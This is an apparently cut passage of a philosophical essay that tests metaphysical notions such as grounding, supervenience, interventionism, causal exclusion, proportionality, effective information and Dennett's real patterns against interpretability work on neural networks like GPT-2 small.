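Fine used the example of the set whose only member is Socrates against the theory that a thing's essential properties are the ones it must have if it exists. Socrates must belong to this set if he exists, so the theory implies that belonging to it is part of what he is. Fine finds this implausible, because nobody needs to know about sets to understand what a person is. Having Socrates as a member does seem to be part of what the set is, so the necessary connection holds in both directions but reflects the nature of only the set. Socrates is also necessarily distinct from the Eiffel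 Tower, though his nature has nothing to do with it.

Fine doubts that a more sophisticated modal test would help. He imagines two philosophers who agree that each person necessarily has exactly one body and one mind, and that this body and mind necessarily belong to that person. One thinks bodies and minds are abstractions from persons, while the other thinks persons and minds are abstractions from bodies. They therefore disagree about what depends on what, even though they agree about everything that could happen.

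Similarly, the two researchers who disagree about SAE features could agree about the result of every possible intervention and still disagree about whether features or neuron values are more fundamental. A conventionalist will say that they disagree only about words. Fine's argument requires only that the dispute make sense, because a definition of essence should not rule out a position that people can understand. That is a fair demand on a definition, but a dispute can make sense even if no fact about the network settles it.

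### Modal facts as evidence

Modal facts are still useful despite these examples. Kment (2015) argues in *Modality, Metaphysics, and Method* that they are evidence about what explains what, as a symptom is evidence of a disease. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes a related worry that philosophers raised early on, that supervenience may be a sign that one thing determines another rather than the determination itself.

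On Kment's account, grounding works through metaphysical laws, many of which state what it is to be a thing of some type. For example, to be a gold atom is to be an atom with atomic number 79. This law and the fact that a particular atom has that number together explain why the atom is gold. A fact's grounds and the metaphysical laws together logically entail the fact. Since these laws could not have been otherwise, the grounds could not have held without the fact also holding.

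Facts that fully ground F could not obtain without F, so if some facts could obtain without it, they are at most part of what grounds it. The inference does not work in reverse, because facts that could not obtain without F may still not ground it. Kment's main example is physicalism, which he formulates roughly as the view that everything is either physical or definable in physical terms and grounded in physical facts. This implies that the physical facts, suitably understood, could not have been the same while anything else differed. But that could also be true if an immaterial god existed necessarily, and physicalists deny that such a god exists.

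When a modal connection does hold, Kment suggests looking for its best explanation. For example, two networks with the same weights, wiring and inputs can't differ in whether a head is a name-mover. A good explanation is that being a name-mover consists in copying names to the output in a certain way, and the matrices and their connections make the head do this. This supports the claim that the weights, with the wiring and inputs, ground the circuit. The file name, however, plays no part in explaining its connection with the probabilities, because the final rescaling step guarantees that they add up to one whatever the file is called.

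Kment goes further and holds that explanation is prior to modality. In his *Précis of Modality and Explanatory Reasoning*, he says that something could easily have happened if it happens in some scenario very close to the actual one, and he defines closeness partly in terms of explanation. As a result, people usually cannot establish an explanatory claim by modal reasoning unless they already know something about the explanations involved. This is a fairly small problem for neural networks, because researchers know the arithmetic exactly and can use it to judge whether a proposed explanation of a modal connection is correct. But a sceptic who doubts that there are any facts about priority will not accept "the best explanation involves grounding" as a neutral reading of the evidence.

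### Same weights, different histories

If two networks could have the same weights but different features, the weights would not fully ground the features. Dasgupta's example of a forged dollar bill illustrates how perfect physical duplicates can differ because of their histories.

In a similar case for networks, one laboratory trains an image classifier on photographs that include real apples. Another laboratory uses photographs of wax apples instead, and by coincidence its images match the first laboratory's pixel for pixel. Both laboratories start from the same random weights, use the same numbered labels, and run the same program on identical hardware, so they end up with identical weights. Both networks contain a direction that becomes active on the images of real or wax apples. Does this direction represent apples in both networks, or apples in one and wax apples in the other?

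*The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) describes two relations that many philosophers think give internal states their content: carrying information about something in the world and having the right history. Teleosemantics, which Ruth Millikan and others developed, relies on history. As *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) summarises the theory, a state represents something only if selection of the right kind produced the mechanism behind it and the rest of the system uses the state in the right way.

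*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) argues that training can play the part for language models that evolution plays for organisms. The function of a set of weights depends on how it helped reduce error during training. Unlike mutations, training steps aren't random, but the paper considers this difference irrelevant to teleosemantics. On a theory like this, one could say that the direction in the first network has the function of responding to apples, and the direction in the second that of responding to wax apples. The two networks would then have different features even though their weights were the same.

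The difference would affect what counts as a mistake. If we show both networks a wax apple, both directions become active. The first network is now misrepresenting wax as fruit, while the second is right. Yet no experiment on the networks could distinguish them, because every ablation and every patch has the same result in both. If features depend on history in this way, a researcher may be unable to identify them from the weights alone.

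One reply is that these networks take a grid of pixel values as input, so in both of them the direction represents some property of the grid, such as a round red patch. This fits the definition of a feature as a property of the input. It also fits GPT-2 small well, because "John has occurred twice" is a fact about the text, whatever the text is about. It fits less well when researchers label a direction "apple" and use it to explain what information the network has about apples.

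Another reply is that history doesn't matter so much. The philosopher Donald Davidson imagined "Swampman", a creature that comes into existence by a physical fluke and matches a person molecule for molecule. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) discusses Swampman as a difficulty for theories that rely on evolution. If content requires an evolutionary history, Swampman's internal states represent nothing, even though he talks and acts like an ordinary person.

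*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) reports a compromise by the philosopher Nicholas Shea. He accepts that a newly created Swampman would not immediately have settled content, but he thinks learning, as well as evolution, could supply the functions that matter for representation. On such a view, a copy of GPT-2 small produced by a random-number generator might have no features at first and acquire some later, without any change to its weights. A view that let learning supply functions only by changing the weights would not allow this.

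None of this affects the claim that the weights, wiring and inputs ground the computation. Both image classifiers have the same circuits if a circuit depends only on which parts affect which others.

History also affects features in a less puzzling way, by changing the weights. *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026) compared pairs of networks that had different training histories but finished on the same data. In 20 paired experiments, most pairs came to behave alike while their internal representations remained measurably different. The difference persisted in a test with 50,000 further updates on shared data. So representations do not supervene on behaviour, at least as the study measured behaviour. This result is compatible with representations supervening on weights, because the networks' different histories gave them different weights.

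### What would change if something else changed

The counterfactual test is closer to what interpretability researchers do. In the simplest version, Y depends on X if Y would have been different had X been different. The philosopher James Woodward developed an influential form of this idea, interventionism, in his 2003 book *Making Things Happen*. Roughly, X is a cause of Y, relative to a chosen set of variables, if some possible intervention on X would change Y while variables on other routes to Y stay fixed at some values.

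To test whether X causes Y, an intervention must alone determine X, overriding whatever normally sets it. It must affect Y only through X, and it must not be correlated with any other cause of Y. These conditions distinguish causes from signs. A falling barometer usually precedes a storm, but pushing the needle down by hand does not bring rain. Similarly, if a probe finds information that the network never uses, changing that information does not change the output.

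Researchers can intervene on networks precisely enough to come close to Woodward's ideal, but the evidence still limits what they can conclude. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use the example of refusal, where a model declines a harmful request. If changing the activations in some layer makes the model refuse more often, that layer affects refusal under the conditions tested. This does not show that the researcher has found *the* mechanism for refusal, or that the same change would work against a new type of attack. A finding that a certain change would have led to refusal on one prompt does not extend to other prompts without a model of how the parts interact.

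Interventionism has a more basic limit as a test of fundamentality. To compare a circuit with the weights, we would want to change the circuit while keeping the weights, wiring and inputs as they are, and see whether the output changes. But the circuit supervenes on these things, so no such intervention is possible. Any experiment that changes what a head does also changes some weight or activation. The test can tell us that a head affects the choice of "Mary", but it can't tell us whether the head or its weights are more fundamental. (Whether one of them is a better candidate for *the* cause depends on further considerations, such as how closely a cause is proportioned to its effect.)

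### Swapping values between inputs

Researchers can, however, use interventions to check whether a network carries out a proposed algorithm. Suppose a network adds three digits a, b and c, and someone proposes that it does so in two steps:

P = a + b
output = P + c

Part of the proposal is that a pattern of activity h in the middle of the network holds P. We can't test this by looking at ordinary inputs and outputs, because a network could get the right total without computing a + b separately.

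To test it, we run the network on a first input (1, 2, 3), whose correct output is 6. We then run it on a second input (4, 6, 1) and save the value of h. Finally, we rerun the first input, replacing h with the saved value. Researchers call this kind of patching an interchange intervention. In the algorithm, the matching change gives P the value 4 + 6 = 10, so the output should be 10 + 3 = 13.

Other results would suggest other roles for h. If h holds only a, the output should be 4 + 2 + 3 = 9. If it holds only b, the output should be 1 + 6 + 3 = 10. If h holds the total, the output should be 11, the total for the second input. If later layers ignore h, the output should stay at 6. One swap can therefore rule out several hypotheses that all predict the right output on ordinary inputs.

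Interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of such swaps on which the network and the algorithm give the same output. If they agree on 940 out of 1,000 random swaps, the IIA is 94%. A low score need not mean that the proposal is partly right. If the network always adds correctly and ignores h, it will still agree with the algorithm whenever the two inputs have the same value of a + b, which is true of 6.7% of pairs if all digits are equally likely. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also points out that researchers usually report IIA as a single number, although they estimate it from a limited sample of swaps. With 1,000 swaps and a score of 94%, sampling alone leaves a margin of error of about 1.5 percentage points either way.

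Causal abstraction is the relation that IIA measures approximately. To state it, we need an alignment map τ, which says which states of the network count as which states of the algorithm. In the example, τ reads P from h. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network under τ if, for every input and every intervention i in some permitted set, with i′ as its counterpart in the algorithm,

τ(state of the network after i) = state of the algorithm after i′

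In other words, intervening on the network and then translating the result gives the same answer as translating first and then intervening on the algorithm. If IIA is 100% on all possible swaps, the network and the algorithm agree in their outputs under every one of those swaps.

Causal abstraction is a much stronger requirement than supervenience, but it includes a form of it. Because τ is a function from network states to algorithm states, identical network states always translate into the same algorithm state. Usually many network states translate into one algorithm state, so the algorithm's state doesn't determine the network's. If τ is one-to-one, as with a rotation of coordinates, each description can be an abstraction of the other. Causal abstraction therefore shows which description is more detailed, but the more detailed one need not ground the other.

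A high IIA doesn't show that the algorithm is unique either. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that an incompatible algorithm may also score highly, and that a flexible enough alignment map can produce a high score even if the network does not carry out the algorithm.

### Two pathways to one output

Counterfactual tests can also miss a part that matters. Dependence is good evidence of an explanatory connection, but a lack of dependence is poor evidence that there is none. Kment gives the example of a laptop that won't charge. If it starts charging when you change only the outlet, you can conclude that the outlet was the problem. If it still doesn't charge, both the old outlet and the adapter may be broken.

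The minimal example in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* has this problem. Parts A and B both copy an input X, which is 0 or 1, and the output Y is 1 if A or B is 1, and otherwise 0. If X is 1 and we switch off only A, B keeps the output at 1, so A seems to do nothing. The same happens with B if we switch off only B.

The four candidate circuits are neither part, A alone, B alone, and both. A common ablation test switches off everything outside the candidate and checks whether the output is still right. The empty circuit fails because it always outputs 0, so its error rate equals the probability that X is 1. The other three circuits make no errors and pass.

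A preference for small circuits rules out {A, B} but still leaves {A} and {B} tied. No measure of simplicity can break the tie if it treats the two parts alike. Choosing {A} because it comes first in the alphabet would be a convention.

The tie disappears if we also test how well each circuit predicts what the full system will do when we set a single part to 0 or 1. Changing a part that a circuit leaves out has no effect on that circuit's prediction.

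| Test | Full system | {A} | {B} | {A, B} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X = 0, no change | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| X = 1, no change | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X = 0, A set to 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| X = 0, B set to 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| X = 1, A set to 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| X = 1, B set to 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Only {A, B} is right every time. Setting A to 1 when X is 0 is an interchange intervention, because 1 is the value A would have on the other input. Interchange interventions can therefore distinguish circuits that the simpler ablation test cannot.

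{A} and {B} each describe part of one structure, though they looked like rival explanations. A alone is enough to produce the right output, and so is B. Both facts follow from the description that includes A, B and the "or". The mistake was to treat "A is enough" as a complete account of how the system produces Y. This gives realists some encouragement, because better questions revealed a single structure where there had seemed to be a choice between explanations.

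The richer tests, combined with a preference for small circuits, can select a circuit that leaves out some internal parts. {A, B} contains every internal part in the example so far, but if we add a part C that also copies X but has no effect on Y, {A, B} and {A, B, C} both pass every test. The preference for small circuits then correctly leaves C out. In a large trained network, though, almost every part may have some small effect on the output, so a circuit that has to predict the result of every intervention exactly may have to include nearly the whole network. To get a short explanation, researchers have to allow some error or leave some interventions out.

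The example is also easy because we knew in advance which interventions would separate the candidates. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes finding such interventions in larger networks as an open problem, because a redundant pathway may matter only in some contexts. Suppose we change the system so that B affects Y only when a second input, Z, is 1. A researcher who tests only inputs with Z = 0 will find that {A} predicts every result, even when B is set to 1.

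Searching through all combinations of attention heads isn't a practical way to avoid this. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, which form 10,296 pairs and about 2 × 10⁴³ subsets, not counting the different sentences to test or the values each head could be set to.

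## Which level of description does the causal work

People who explain a network by its features usually mean that the features have effects. For example, they say that GPT-2 small scores "Mary" above "John" because activity in its middle layers represents that "John" has occurred twice. But the activations in those layers already determine the output, so it is hard to see what is left for the feature to cause. Jaegwon Kim made this form of argument famous in the philosophy of mind, where the question was how a desire could cause an action if brain events were enough to cause it. If the argument works for networks, there is a causal reason to privilege the lower level, even if being more fundamental does not make an explanation better.

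### The exclusion argument

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and the Causal Exclusion Problem* sets out four principles that are plausible one by one but seem inconsistent together. Applied to GPT-2 small, they are:

1. **Higher-level causation.** The repeated-name feature causes the network to score "Mary" above "John".
2. **Completeness.** The activations in a layer, together with the later weights and wiring, are sufficient for the output.
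3. **Distinctness.** The feature is not identical to the pattern of activations that carries it on this occasion.
4. **Exclusion.** Nothing has more than one sufficient cause at a time, except in cases of genuine overdetermination.

If the last three are true, the activations exclude the feature, and the first is false.

Philosophers support completeness for the brain by appealing to conservation laws and the progress of neuroscience. For a network, we can check completeness directly by saving every activation that passes from one layer to the next, for every token, and computing the output from those numbers and the later weights alone. Distinctness is plausible because "John" might occur twice both in a sentence about a river and in a sentence about a store, and the two sentences would produce different activations.

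The exception in the exclusion principle covers cases like a house that burns down because someone drops a match just as lightning strikes. Either cause would have been enough, and the two are independent. A feature and the activations that carry it are not independent, so the exception doesn't cover them. The words "at a time" allow for causal chains. The activations in layer 5 and layer 6 are both sufficient for the output, but they don't compete, because the earlier ones produce the later ones.

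On Kim's stronger reading of the principle, an event with one sufficient cause has no other cause, even a partial one, so calling the feature only a partial cause would not help.

Someone who accepts the argument can conclude that features are epiphenomenal, meaning that the network produces them but they have no effects. A reductionist will instead deny that a feature is distinct from the activations and say it is a quantity calculated from them, such as a weighted sum. That seems right for many features, but many different patterns of activation give the same weighted sum, so we can still ask whether the sum or the whole pattern caused the output.

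The exclusion argument can't show that activations, rather than features, are the real causes of a network's output. The voltages in the chip are also sufficient for the output, so the same reasoning would leave the activations with nothing to cause. In Robertson and Wilson's volume on levels of explanation, the philosopher Brad Weslake holds that if the exclusion problem arises for mental causes, it arises for every cause above the most complete level.

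### Why two levels need not compete

A toy network has a middle layer with two activations, h₁ and h₂. The next layer depends only on their sum, s = h₁ + h₂, and the network outputs "Mary" if s is greater than 1 and "John" otherwise. On one input, the activations are (1, 1), so s is 2 and the output is "Mary".

The pattern (1, 1) is sufficient for "Mary", and so is the sum's being 2. The sum is 2 because the activations are (1, 1), so these are not two separate processes that happen to produce the same output, as with the match and the lightning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* describes a test for real overdetermination, which is whether each cause would have produced the effect without the other. The toy network fails this test because the activations could not be (1, 1) without the sum being 2.

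Yablo's *Superproportionality and Mind-Body Relations* makes a similar point about parts and wholes. Suppose a trainer has taught a pigeon to peck at patches that are both red and round. Being red and round is sufficient for a patch to make the pigeon peck, but the patch's redness is still relevant. A layer's activations are like a long conjunction, and each feature is one part of it.

Kim's defenders can answer that a cause has to produce its effect, and that once the activations have produced it, nothing is left for another cause to produce. This is persuasive if causing something is like pushing it, but less so if causing it means making a difference to it, because two descriptions can both identify something that makes a difference to the same effect. Raatikainen (2018), in *Kim on Causation and Mental Causation*, argues that the premises of the exclusion argument do not fit well with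 any systematic theory of causation.

Some philosophers have tried to keep the levels apart instead, by saying that mental events cause only other mental events. The equivalent for networks is that features cause only later features, while activations cause later activations. *Mental Causation, Autonomy and Action Theory* examines a difficulty for this view called Edwards's Dictum. The activations in a later layer already fix the features in that layer, which seems to leave nothing for earlier features to cause. The view also has trouble with outputs, because researchers want to explain the same output, the word "Mary", at both levels.

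### Holding the lower level fixed

The philosopher Michael Baumgartner revived the exclusion argument using definitions from Woodward's interventionism, a theory that seems well suited to defending features because researchers can change a feature and see whether the output changes. Under those definitions, an intervention on a feature must not affect the output by any route that bypasses the feature. But nobody can change the feature without changing the activations, which also affect the output. Baumgartner's argument implies that no proper intervention on the feature is possible and that the feature therefore causes nothing.

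The usual reply is that we should not try to hold the activations fixed when we test whether a feature is a cause. Suppose a plant grows better if a region gets more than 70 millimetres of rain in a month. Nobody would test whether crossing that threshold matters by trying to cross it while keeping the exact rainfall the same. Weslake generalises this into the rule that, when we test a possible cause, we have to control only for variables that we could set independently of it. A feature and the activations that fix it cannot both appear in one causal model, so the activations are not a rival cause that the experimenter should have controlled for.

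Vera Hoffmann-Kolss, in the same volume, shows that a looser version of the reply fails if it exempts from being held fixed any variable that helps determine the supposed cause. Suppose a person always takes an ineffective pill with a large glass of water, and the water relieves a headache. To see that the pill does nothing, we must hold the water fixed. Define a new variable E, which is 1 if the person takes both the pill and the water or neither, and 0 otherwise. E and the water together determine whether the person took the pill. For example, if E is 1 and the person drank the water, they also took the pill. The pill therefore supervenes on a set of variables that includes the water, so the water need not be held fixed, and the pill is wrongly counted as a cause of the relief. The same method can exempt almost any variable, and if compound variables like E are banned, more complicated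 ones can replace them.

Weslake's rule avoids this result, because one can drink water without taking the pill. But the rule requires us to know what could vary independently. Hoffmann-Kolss gives the example of a pendulum, whose length determines its period by a law of physics. Length causes period, so we must allow both in the same model. We therefore need a notion of possibility that allows violations of the laws of physics but doesn't allow a feature to vary independently of its base, which is a substantial metaphysical commitment. This is less of a problem for neural networks, because researchers can set two different activations to any values, but can't set them to (1, 1) and make their sum 3.

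The rule works less well for features that depend on something outside the network. If history helps determine what a direction represents, changing only the history would change the feature but not the output. If we hold the history fixed, we can change the feature only by changing the activations, which may change the output. Under the interventionist definition, the feature counts as a cause if it is a cause in at least one suitable model.

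Weslake thinks this exposes a weakness in interventionism, because the same reasoning applies to a pocket calculator. What its internal states mean depends partly on how people interpret them. If we hold the interpretation fixed, changing the meaning of a state requires changing the state physically, which can change the display. So the meaning would count as a cause of the display, which Weslake thinks is plainly wrong. But we can't reject every case with this structure, because the presence of air does cause a struck match to light, although only the oxygen matters. Weslake leaves it to interventionists to explain the difference between the calculator and the match. For a direction labeled "apple", a successful intervention shows that the activity affects the output, but not that the activity's being about apples, rather than wax or red pixels, plays any causal part.

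### Proportionality

Interventions on features can also be ambiguous. In the toy network, setting s to 2 has a clear result, since (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0.5, 1.5) all lead to "Mary". But in a different network that outputs "Mary" only if h₁ exceeds 1.5, setting s to 2 doesn't determine the output, because (2, 0) gives "Mary" and (1, 1) gives "John". This suggests that a higher-level cause is a good one when all the ways of realising it have the same effect.

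Yablo's principle of proportionality develops this thought. In his best-known example, a pigeon that has learned to peck at red things sees a scarlet patch and pecks. On Yablo's principle, it pecked because the patch was red, not because it was scarlet. "Scarlet" is too specific, since the pigeon would have pecked at any other shade of red, and "coloured" is too general, since it would not have pecked at a patch of some colour other than red.

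Yablo says that one possible cause, x, screens off another, y, from an effect if the effect would still have occurred had x occurred without y. A cause must screen off anything it is part of, and none of its parts may screen it off. He uses "part" in an unusual sense, in which being red is part of being scarlet and drinking is part of guzzling.

In the toy network, s = 2 screens off the pattern (1, 1), because another pattern with the same sum would also have led to "Mary". Similarly, a feature is a better cause than the exact activations if many activation patterns with the same feature value give the same output. Researchers can test this by swapping in activations from many sentences in which the feature has the same value. In GPT-2 small, they would have to choose carefully which effect to measure. If a swap also replaces "Mary" with "Tom", the network may answer "Tom" while still suppressing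 "John". The repeated-name feature may therefore be proportional to the low score of "John" without being proportional to the choice of "Mary".

However, a sum of 1.5 would also have produced "Mary", so "s is greater than 1" screens off "s is 2" and is the more proportional cause. But "s is greater than 1" is just the condition for the output we wanted to explain. If the effect is the word, the most proportional cause tends to be "whatever leads to this word", which tells us little about the mechanism. If the network instead produced a score equal to s, the exact sum would be the proportional cause. The right level therefore depends on how finely the person asking chooses to describe the effect. Given that description, the network determines which differences in the activations matter.

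Philosophers have also questioned whether the pigeon is a good model for minds and brains. *Determination and mental causation* (1997) and *Crimson brain, red mind* both deny that mental properties relate to physical ones as red relates to scarlet. *Crimson brain, red mind* argues, among other things, that no property can be a specific version of more than one general property. A layer's activations carry many unrelated features at once, so they don't resemble a shade of a single colour either. But they are more like the patch that is both red and round, so this objection is less of a problem for features than for Yablo's account of the mind.

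We also shouldn't expect a feature to beat every rival description. Yablo calls that demand "superproportionality" and estimates how often it would leave no cause. If each candidate is as likely as not to screen off any other, and the chances are independent, the probability that no candidate meets it is 56% with two candidates and 98% with five. He admits that these statistics are crude. But there are far more than five ways to describe a layer, so probably none of them would beat all the others.

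### Which variables are on offer

Laura Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, objects that the verdict in favour of "red" depends on which variables we compare. Suppose a variable has only two values, scarlet and cyan, and the pigeon pecks if the patch is scarlet but not if it is cyan. Every change in this variable changes the effect, so "scarlet" now seems just as proportional as "red" did. We can do the same with the toy network by using a variable with only the values (1, 1) and (0, 0). The output is "Mary" for one and "John" for the other, so the exact pattern looks like a perfectly proportional cause.

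A natural response is to require that the values cover every possibility. "Scarlet or cyan" fails this requirement because the patch might have been crimson. "Scarlet or not scarlet" covers everything but isn't proportional, because the pigeon also pecks at other shades of red, so "red or not red" does better.

But this requirement can favour descriptions that are too general. If the pigeon also pecks whenever someone tickles it, the most proportional variable is whether the patch is red *or* someone tickles the pigeon. If a network has two unrelated mechanisms that each produce "Mary", then "at least one of them is active" is more proportional than a description of either one alone, but it combines two mechanisms that a mechanistic account should separate.

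We could avoid this by allowing only natural variables. Hoffmann-Kolss considers restricting variables by naturalness or fundamentality for her own problem. But whether features are more natural than neurons, or than arbitrary combinations of neurons, is part of what we hoped to learn from proportionality. A conventionalist can say that researchers choose the variables and proportionality only ranks them. Even so, the ranking doesn't depend on what researchers prefer, and some proposed features will rank low.

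### Effective information

Erik Hoel and his colleagues Larissa Albantakis and Giulio Tononi proposed in 2013 that one could measure which level is causally strongest. Their measure, effective information, asks how much a system's current state tells us about its next state when an experimenter sets the current state at random, choosing each possibility equally often:

EI = H(next state) − average H(next state, given the state that was set)

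H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. We can calculate EI for a detailed description of a system and again after grouping some of its states. Hoel calls it causal emergence when the grouped description has the higher EI.

Imagine a system with four states. From state 1, 2 or 3, it moves to one of those same three states at random, with equal probability. State 4 always stays where it is. If we set the four states equally often, each is also equally likely to come next, so H(next state) is 2 bits. In three cases out of four, log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits of uncertainty remain after we know which state we set. In the fourth case, none remains. The result is

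EI = 2 − (3/4 × 1.58) ≈ 0.81 bits

Suppose we group states 1 to 3 as A and call state 4 B. A always leads to A, and B always leads to B. If we set A and B equally often, the next state has 1 bit of uncertainty, and knowing which one we set removes all of it. EI is therefore 1 bit, which is higher than for the ungrouped description.

The gain doesn't require randomness. If states 1 to 3 all moved to state 1, the values would still be 0.81 and 1. This matters for neural networks because the calculation that turns text into scores is deterministic, apart from rounding effects.

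The standard objection is that the two calculations use different experiments. Setting the four states equally often means setting A three-quarters of the time. Setting A and B equally often means setting state 4 half of the time. If we use the same frequencies at both levels, the difference vanishes:

| How often we set each state | Four states | Two groups |
|---|---|---|
| States 1 to 4: 1/4 each | 0.81 bits | 0.81 bits |
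| States 1 to 3: 1/6 each; state 4: 1/2 | 1 bit | 1 bit |

Hoel compares the top left of this table with the bottom right. In general, grouping states can't increase the information that one state carries about the next if the underlying frequencies stay the same. *Causal Emergence* (Frederick Eberhardt and Lin Lin Lee, 2022) traces several problems with the theory to its averaging steps and to a uniform distribution that does not come from the system.

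The meaning of "uniform" is also unclear for a language model. A feature's strength can vary continuously, and choosing its value uniformly gives a different distribution from choosing the square of its value uniformly. Most random combinations of activations would never arise from any text, so a level could rank highest because of how the network behaves in states it never enters.

Hoel replied in a 2017 paper that a good higher-level description works like a code that makes fuller use of a communication channel. This explains the example, but the four-state description can also reach the channel's maximum of 1 bit if we choose the right frequencies. Renzo Comolatti and Hoel later found causal emergence with more than a dozen other measures of causation, which suggests that it is not a quirk of effective information. In *Causal Emergence 2.0* (2025), Hoel starts from how sufficient and how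 necessary causes are for their effects, and calculates what each level adds instead of picking a single level.

This approach has some merit in the four-state example. A is both sufficient and necessary for A to come next, however often we set each state. State 1 is sufficient but not necessary, since states 2 and 3 also lead to A. The probability of A without state 1 depends on how often we set the other states. It is 2/3 if we set them equally often and 2/5 if we use the second row of the table. But under any distribution, the differences among states 1, 2 and 3 never affect what happens next. This is a good reason to group them, but it doesn't show that the group has causal power that its members lack.

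### "Only" predicting tokens

Critics often say that a language model only predicts tokens or only multiplies matrices, and infer that it can't reason or understand. Raphaël Millière and Cameron Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, call this inference the redescription fallacy. It concludes that a system lacks some higher-level process because the system can be described in simpler terms, without showing that a system fitting that description couldn't have the process. The same reasoning would imply that a piano can't produce harmony because it is a collection of hammers that strike strings.

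"Predicts tokens" describes what the model outputs and how it was trained, but not how it works. "Multiplies matrices" describes some of the steps in between, but omits the non-linear functions between the multiplications. Without those functions, a network with many layers could have no more power than a single layer, because two matrix multiplications in a row are equivalent to one.

The critic also needs to justify the word "only". Without that word, the description is compatible with higher-level processes. If "only" means that the arithmetic excludes them, the critic is relying on something like the exclusion principle, which would also rule out thought in brains. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, point out that a network's behaviour stays opaque even to someone with complete knowledge of its low-level components. A person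 could therefore know every multiplication in GPT-2 small without knowing whether it drops repeated names.

A low-level description can sometimes show that a system lacks a process. For example, a language model that is just a table of the most likely next token after each token cannot find the repeated name in our sentence about John and Mary. The sentence ends in "to", so the table gives the same answer whether John or Mary gives the drink. Information about which name is repeated never reaches the output. This argument avoids the redescription fallacy because it shows which step the system cannot perform.

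Millière and Buckner's charge removes a bad argument against higher-level accounts, but it doesn't support any particular one. A piano can produce harmony, but someone may be hitting its keys at random. Likewise, a transformer with random weights multiplies matrices and outputs token probabilities, but it has learned nothing. A more abstract description can also be uninformative. Gauderis and colleagues note that calling a component "a mathematical function" is valid but trivial, and they ask for explanations detailed enough to reconstruct what each component does.

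Cao and Yamins (2021) make a related demand of models of the brain in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*. A mechanistic model has to leave out some detail, but it should keep enough to be "runnable" and reproduce the behaviour it explains. Its parts must also map onto the real system. The three-step name algorithm is runnable, and researchers can test whether GPT-2 small contains matching steps. "The network understands gifts" is not runnable until someone specifies what the network would do with that understanding.

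## Epistemic tests, from derivability to compression

Epistemic tests compare two accounts of a network by what someone could derive, predict or compress using each one. The simplest test ranks accounts only by what a perfect reasoner could derive from them, and it always puts the weights first. If we also count the effort of deriving it, a circuit or an algorithm can rank above the weights.

### Deriving one account from another

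The philosophers David Chalmers and Frank Jackson argued in 2001 that a perfect reasoner who knew enough basic truths about the world, including all of physics, could work out the ordinary truths without further observation. For example, someone who knew the position and behaviour of every H₂O molecule could work out that there is water in the lakes. This relation is called a priori entailment, because one can know by reasoning alone that if the basic truths hold, the ordinary ones do too. Chalmers and Jackson were mainly interested in whether science could explain consciousness in this way, but their idea also suggests a test for whether one thing is more fundamental than another. X is more fundamental than Y if someone who knew all of X could work out Y, but not vice versa.

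The weights are more fundamental than the circuit under the derivability test, as they were under the supervenience test. A perfect reasoner who had GPT-2 small's weights, architecture and inputs could work out which heads move names, provided they understood what "moving a name" meant. Nobody could work out the weights from a description of the circuit, because different weights can implement the same circuit.

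This result tells us very little about GPT-2 small, because it would be the same for a network with random weights or one that nobody had ever examined. The test also ignores how long the derivation takes. GPT-2 small performs roughly a hundred million multiplications per token, so a person doing one per second without stopping would need about three years for one token. That person "could" derive the answer "Mary", but people usually want an explanation so that they can avoid this work.

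Deriving a fact is also different from explaining it. In a standard example from the philosophy of science, one can use the angle of the sun to calculate a flagpole's height from the length of its shadow, or the length of the shadow from the height. The height helps explain the shadow's length, but not the reverse, so derivability alone doesn't show which fact explains the other.

The same problem arises inside networks. Suppose a network adds numbers on a clock with 113 hours, and one of its neurons has one weight for each of the 113 possible inputs. We can list the weights themselves, or use a Fourier transform to list the coefficients of the waves that add up to them. Each list can be calculated exactly from the other, so the derivability test cannot rank them. But if the weights follow a single wave, the second list is zero except for that wave's coefficients, while the first looks like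 113 unrelated numbers. To capture this difference, a test has to consider how long each description is.

### Patterns that shorten a description

Daniel Dennett proposed a test of this kind in his 1991 paper *Real Patterns*. He suggested that a pattern in some data is real if it can be used to describe the data more briefly than listing every detail. His example was the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on or off at each step depending on how many of their neighbours are on. One shape, called a glider, consists of five cells and reappears one square further along the diagonal every four steps. To find out where a lone glider will be after 400 steps, we could update the whole grid 400 times, or divide 400 by 4 and move the shape 100 squares along the diagonal. The second method fails if the glider hits something, but it takes so much less computation that the risk may be worth taking.

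A pattern can have exceptions and still pass the test. Suppose a network answers 1,000 prompts, each with one of two names, and each name is right about half the time. Listing the answers takes 1 bit per prompt, or 1,000 bits. If a rule predicts 80% of the answers, we can instead state the rule and list its exceptions. With an efficient code, the exceptions take about 722 bits, or 0.72 bits per prompt. The rule therefore makes the description shorter if we can state it in fewer than 278 bits, or about 35 characters of ordinary text. With a million prompts, the limit rises to about 278,000 bits. Whether an imperfect algorithm counts as a real pattern therefore depends partly on how much behaviour we want it to cover.

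Dennett accepted that two people could find different real patterns in the same data. One might prefer a simple pattern with many exceptions and the other a complicated pattern with few, and he thought there might be no deeper fact about which of them was right. A pattern that passes his test is more than a convenient fiction, but it isn't necessarily privileged.

A pattern can also be real without corresponding to any particular part of the network. In an article about what language models can teach linguists, Futrell and Mahowald argued that the structures linguists describe are real patterns in human minds and in neural networks. They replied to commentaries on it in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026). They report that two commentators, Nefdt and Ladyman, suggested that their argument gets Dennett's picture backwards, because complex patterns in the Game of Life arise from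 simple rules, whereas Futrell and Mahowald describe a neat theory on top of a messy system.

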